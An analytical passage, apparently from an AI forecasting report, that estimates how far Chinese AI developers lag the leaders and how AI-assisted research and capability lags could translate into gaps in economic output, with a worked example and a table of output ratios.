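Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that leading companies can speed up their own research by running more copies of better models, but thought the effect at the time was perhaps noticeable but not decisive. By November the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. No similar estimate exists for the Chinese developers, so nobody can say how much of this speed-up is an advantage over them.

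The measured lags do not yet clearly show that the gap is widening. For hacking, UK AISI's July estimate of 4 to 7 months and Epoch AI's October estimate of 6 to 7 months are too close to show a change, especially since the tests were different. Artificial Analysis's scores suggest a larger gap, while LiveBench's suggest a smaller one. Even if the gap is growing, tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation could be the cause.

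A lag measured in months would also be slow to show that the leader had sped up. Suppose a follower is seven months behind and keeps its old pace while the leader suddenly works 1.7 times as fast. For the next seven months the follower covers ground that the leader covered at the old pace, so it stays exactly seven months behind. After a year the measured lag is only about nine months, although the distance between them has grown from 7 to 15.4 months of progress at the old pace.

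The gap in scores would start to grow at once. If scores kept pace with progress, it would rise from about 8 points to 18 on Epoch AI's index over that year. An index with fixed tests would therefore give the earliest warning that AI-assisted research was moving the leaders further ahead of everyone else, but it would not measure any advantage that existed only in unreleased models.

### What these lags would mean for output

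An AI lead has so far given little advantage in output. With Forethought's doubling time of 30 years, the 2^(*L*/*D*) rule gives the following output ratios for two otherwise equal economies. The last row uses CAISI's estimate plus a four-month delay before release.

| Lag | Leader's size relative to follower if output doubles every 30 years | If output doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.008 | 16 |
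| 8 months | 1.016 | 256 |
| 12 months | 1.023 | 4,096 |

At present growth, a one-year lead would make the leader's economy only about 2 percent larger than the follower's. If output doubled every month, the shortest lag in the table would give the leader 94 percent of their joint output. Both figures assume that a lag in AI becomes an equal lag in production, which would require the leader to have the factories and robots to use its AI immediately.

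They also assume that lags stay the same while growth becomes 360 times as fast. An eight-month lag would have to shrink to about 16 hours to be worth only 1.6 percent of output at the faster pace. Copying the recipe that quickly would not be enough, because the follower would still have to train a model. Epoch AI uses three months as an example length for a training run. With a monthly doubling time, the leader would become eight times as large in that period. To avoid falling that far behind, the follower would need much faster training or would have to steal the finished model.
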